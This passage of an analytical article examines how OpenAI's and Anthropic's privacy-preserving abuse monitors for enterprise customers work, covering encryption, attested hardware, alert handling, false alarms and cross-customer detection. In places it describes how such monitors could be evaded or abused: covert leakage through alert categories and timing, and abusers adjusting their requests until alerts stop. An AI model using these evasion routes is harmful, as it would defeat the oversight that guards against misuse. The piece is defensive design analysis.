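The key does not protect text while software is using it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model, so the monitoring software must decrypt the text before analysing it. OpenAI says its employees cannot read stored content because they have no copy of the customer's keys. That is a good safeguard against an employee who opens the files, but a weaker one against an employee who can change the program that has permission to decrypt them.

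The model also has to read the original prompt, before the record reaches the customer's storage. In the Dragos study, intruders were apparently copying traffic as it entered the hosts' systems, so customer-held keys on the stored records would not have stopped them.

### Secure hardware and remote attestation

Secure hardware can protect text during processing. The technique, called confidential computing, works roughly as follows:

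1. A processor runs the program in an isolated area and encrypts its memory, so that an administrator of the machine cannot read it.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key tied to the chip. This signed statement is the remote attestation.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. It releases the decryption key only if they match.

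OpenAI is testing a product of this kind, called Private Inference, with a closed group of customers. Altman, its chief executive, announced the test on 25 November. According to Metz, the product aims to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its technology is processing them. Private Inference is separate from Private Safety Processing. Any monitor for Private Inference traffic would also have to run inside the protected area.

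Attestation establishes which program is running, but that program could still be harmful. An approved monitor could contain code that copies whole prompts into its alerts, and its hash would still match. Somebody therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with the approved hash. Reviewing the monitor is harder when part of it is a neural network, because inspecting the network's weights doesn't reveal everything it will flag.

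Restricting what can leave the protected area is a useful second defence. With 16 alert categories and four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most 6 bits. A malicious program would need about 1,000 alerts to leak 750 characters, or roughly 125 words. A customer who received a copy of every alert would notice that many. The timing of alerts could also carry some information, so the system should release them on a fixed schedule.

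Secure hardware is vulnerable to people with physical access to the server. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses that access to extract secret attestation keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The company that owns the data centre has such access. Secure hardware therefore protects customers well against remote intruders and ordinary administrators, but less well against a host that deliberately attacks it.

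### Can outsiders verify the promises?

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that customers ask where a company stores their data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. With these two systems, customers also need to ask who can change the monitoring software and who would find out if they did.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible and saw verification as the difficult part. He commented in August, before the white paper came out, but customers still need evidence that the servers are running the design it describes.

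Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that others can audit those guarantees. He also lists difficulties with trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates, and calls this an "open area of exploration".

If a developer updates its detector every week, the customer has to approve a new hash 52 times a year. A customer that inspects each version will fall behind on new attacks, and one that approves every version automatically gains little from the approval step. An outside auditor could inspect each release for all customers and record its hash in a public log. Apple does part of this by publishing the software for the servers that handle some of its AI requests, so that researchers can examine it.

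Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards control the audit logs of their own storage, so they can already see when the monitoring software reads their records and investigate any access that does not fit the software's normal pattern. The logs will not show what the software did with the text afterwards, or whether someone had copied the prompt earlier.

No independent evaluation of either system appears to have been published, and neither company's launch announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried Anthropic's system before the beta. The companies quoted in Anthropic's announcement praise the system, but several of them helped design it, and their praise is mostly about who holds the logs and keys. This is good evidence that the design suits a bank's rules, but it does not show how many attacks the monitor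 catches.

A large operator could measure part of this by staging attacks on invented data, after agreeing on the test with the developer to avoid having its account closed. If the monitor caught all ten staged attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind could still be as low as 74%. If it missed five of them, the operator would know it needed other defences.

### Who clears a false alarm?

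Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers of flagged activity help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under its system those reviewers work for the customer, so a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself, as Help Net Security points out.

The customer's staff know things that the developer's reviewers do not. A hospital, for example, can find out in minutes that a series of questions about nerve agents came from its toxicologist. But its staff get little practice with real attacks. If the monitor raises one false alarm per 100,000 requests and the hospital sends 10,000 requests a day, its staff will see about 36 false alarms a year. If the hospital is attacked once in ten years, they will clear about 365 false alarms for each real one, and they could easily clear the real one by mistake. A developer that reviewed the alarms of 1,000 such hospitals would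 see about 100 real attacks a year.

Anthropic depends on customers' verdicts to improve its detector. If hurried security teams mark real attacks as harmless, Anthropic will receive wrong labels and may make the detector less sensitive. It could guard against this by sending customers a few staged cases and measuring how often they judge them correctly.

Under OpenAI's design, the company may have to act on a signal that amounts to "biological, severe" without being able to read the request. If it suspends the hospital's account, the hospital can appeal, but the natural way to win is to send OpenAI the confidential text the arrangement was meant to protect. The hospital could remove patients' names first. For privileged or classified material, OpenAI and the customer could agree in advance on an outside reviewer with the right clearance, who would read the text on the customer's premises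 and report only a conclusion.

Gogia thinks zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation but does not remove it. He adds that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record and that OpenAI has not claimed it is one. An operator that may have to explain an incident to a regulator should keep its own readable logs for as long as the law allows.

### When the customer or an insider is the abuser

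Sending alerts to the customer works well when the abuser is an outside thief. It also works against most dishonest employees, because the security team can compare their requests with their jobs. It works badly if the employee runs the storage account or belongs to the security team, because that person might delete the records, withdraw the key or close the Safety Case. Anthropic also receives an alert, which is a partial safeguard, since Anthropic would at least know that a case had existed. The customer should also send a copy of each alert to a second department, such as internal audit, and no single administrator should be able to delete the records.

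If the whole organisation is misusing the system, alerts can help it avoid detection. For example, a group planning a cyberattack would learn which of its sessions had raised suspicion and could keep changing its approach until the alerts stopped.

The developer could also lose leads. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's investigators discovered a whole platform by following up on a blocked request that mentioned a military institute. If that platform had been using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would probably have seen a biological alert without the detail that made it worth pursuing, and the platform's operator would have been responsible for investigating.

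Anthropic protects against misuse by customers mainly by admitting only eligible organisations. That should exclude most front companies, and a large bank has a lot to lose from being caught. It does not exclude a genuine company that later starts to misuse the model or resells its access. In those cases, Anthropic can still use its checks on single requests, the categories of the alerts, and account records such as payment details and usage volume. A sudden series of severe alerts that the customer always marks as harmless would be a good reason to ask questions, or to suspend access until the customer lets an agreed reviewer investigate.

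### Patterns across customers

Storing each customer's text in a separate account makes it harder for the developer to compare customers. If a thief steals keys from ten hospitals and splits an attack evenly among them, each hospital's records may contain too little evidence to trigger an alert, and then nothing reaches the developer.

Account metadata can fill some of the gap. If one unfamiliar network address uses ten hospitals' API keys in one night, the developer can see that without reading a prompt. Alerts can help too, because a rare category of alert is more worrying when it appears at five hospitals in one week than at one. On Bedrock, where the whole data flow stays with Amazon, it is less clear that Anthropic would receive the information needed to compare hospitals in this way.

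Comparing customers would be easier if the monitors also shared evidence too weak to trigger an alert. Each hospital's monitor could calculate a suspicion score for every network address and send the scores, without any text, to a program running on attested hardware. The program would add up each address's scores and release a result only when the total crossed a threshold. The hospitals would have to agree to this, since even a score reveals something about their work. Neither developer has announced such a service.
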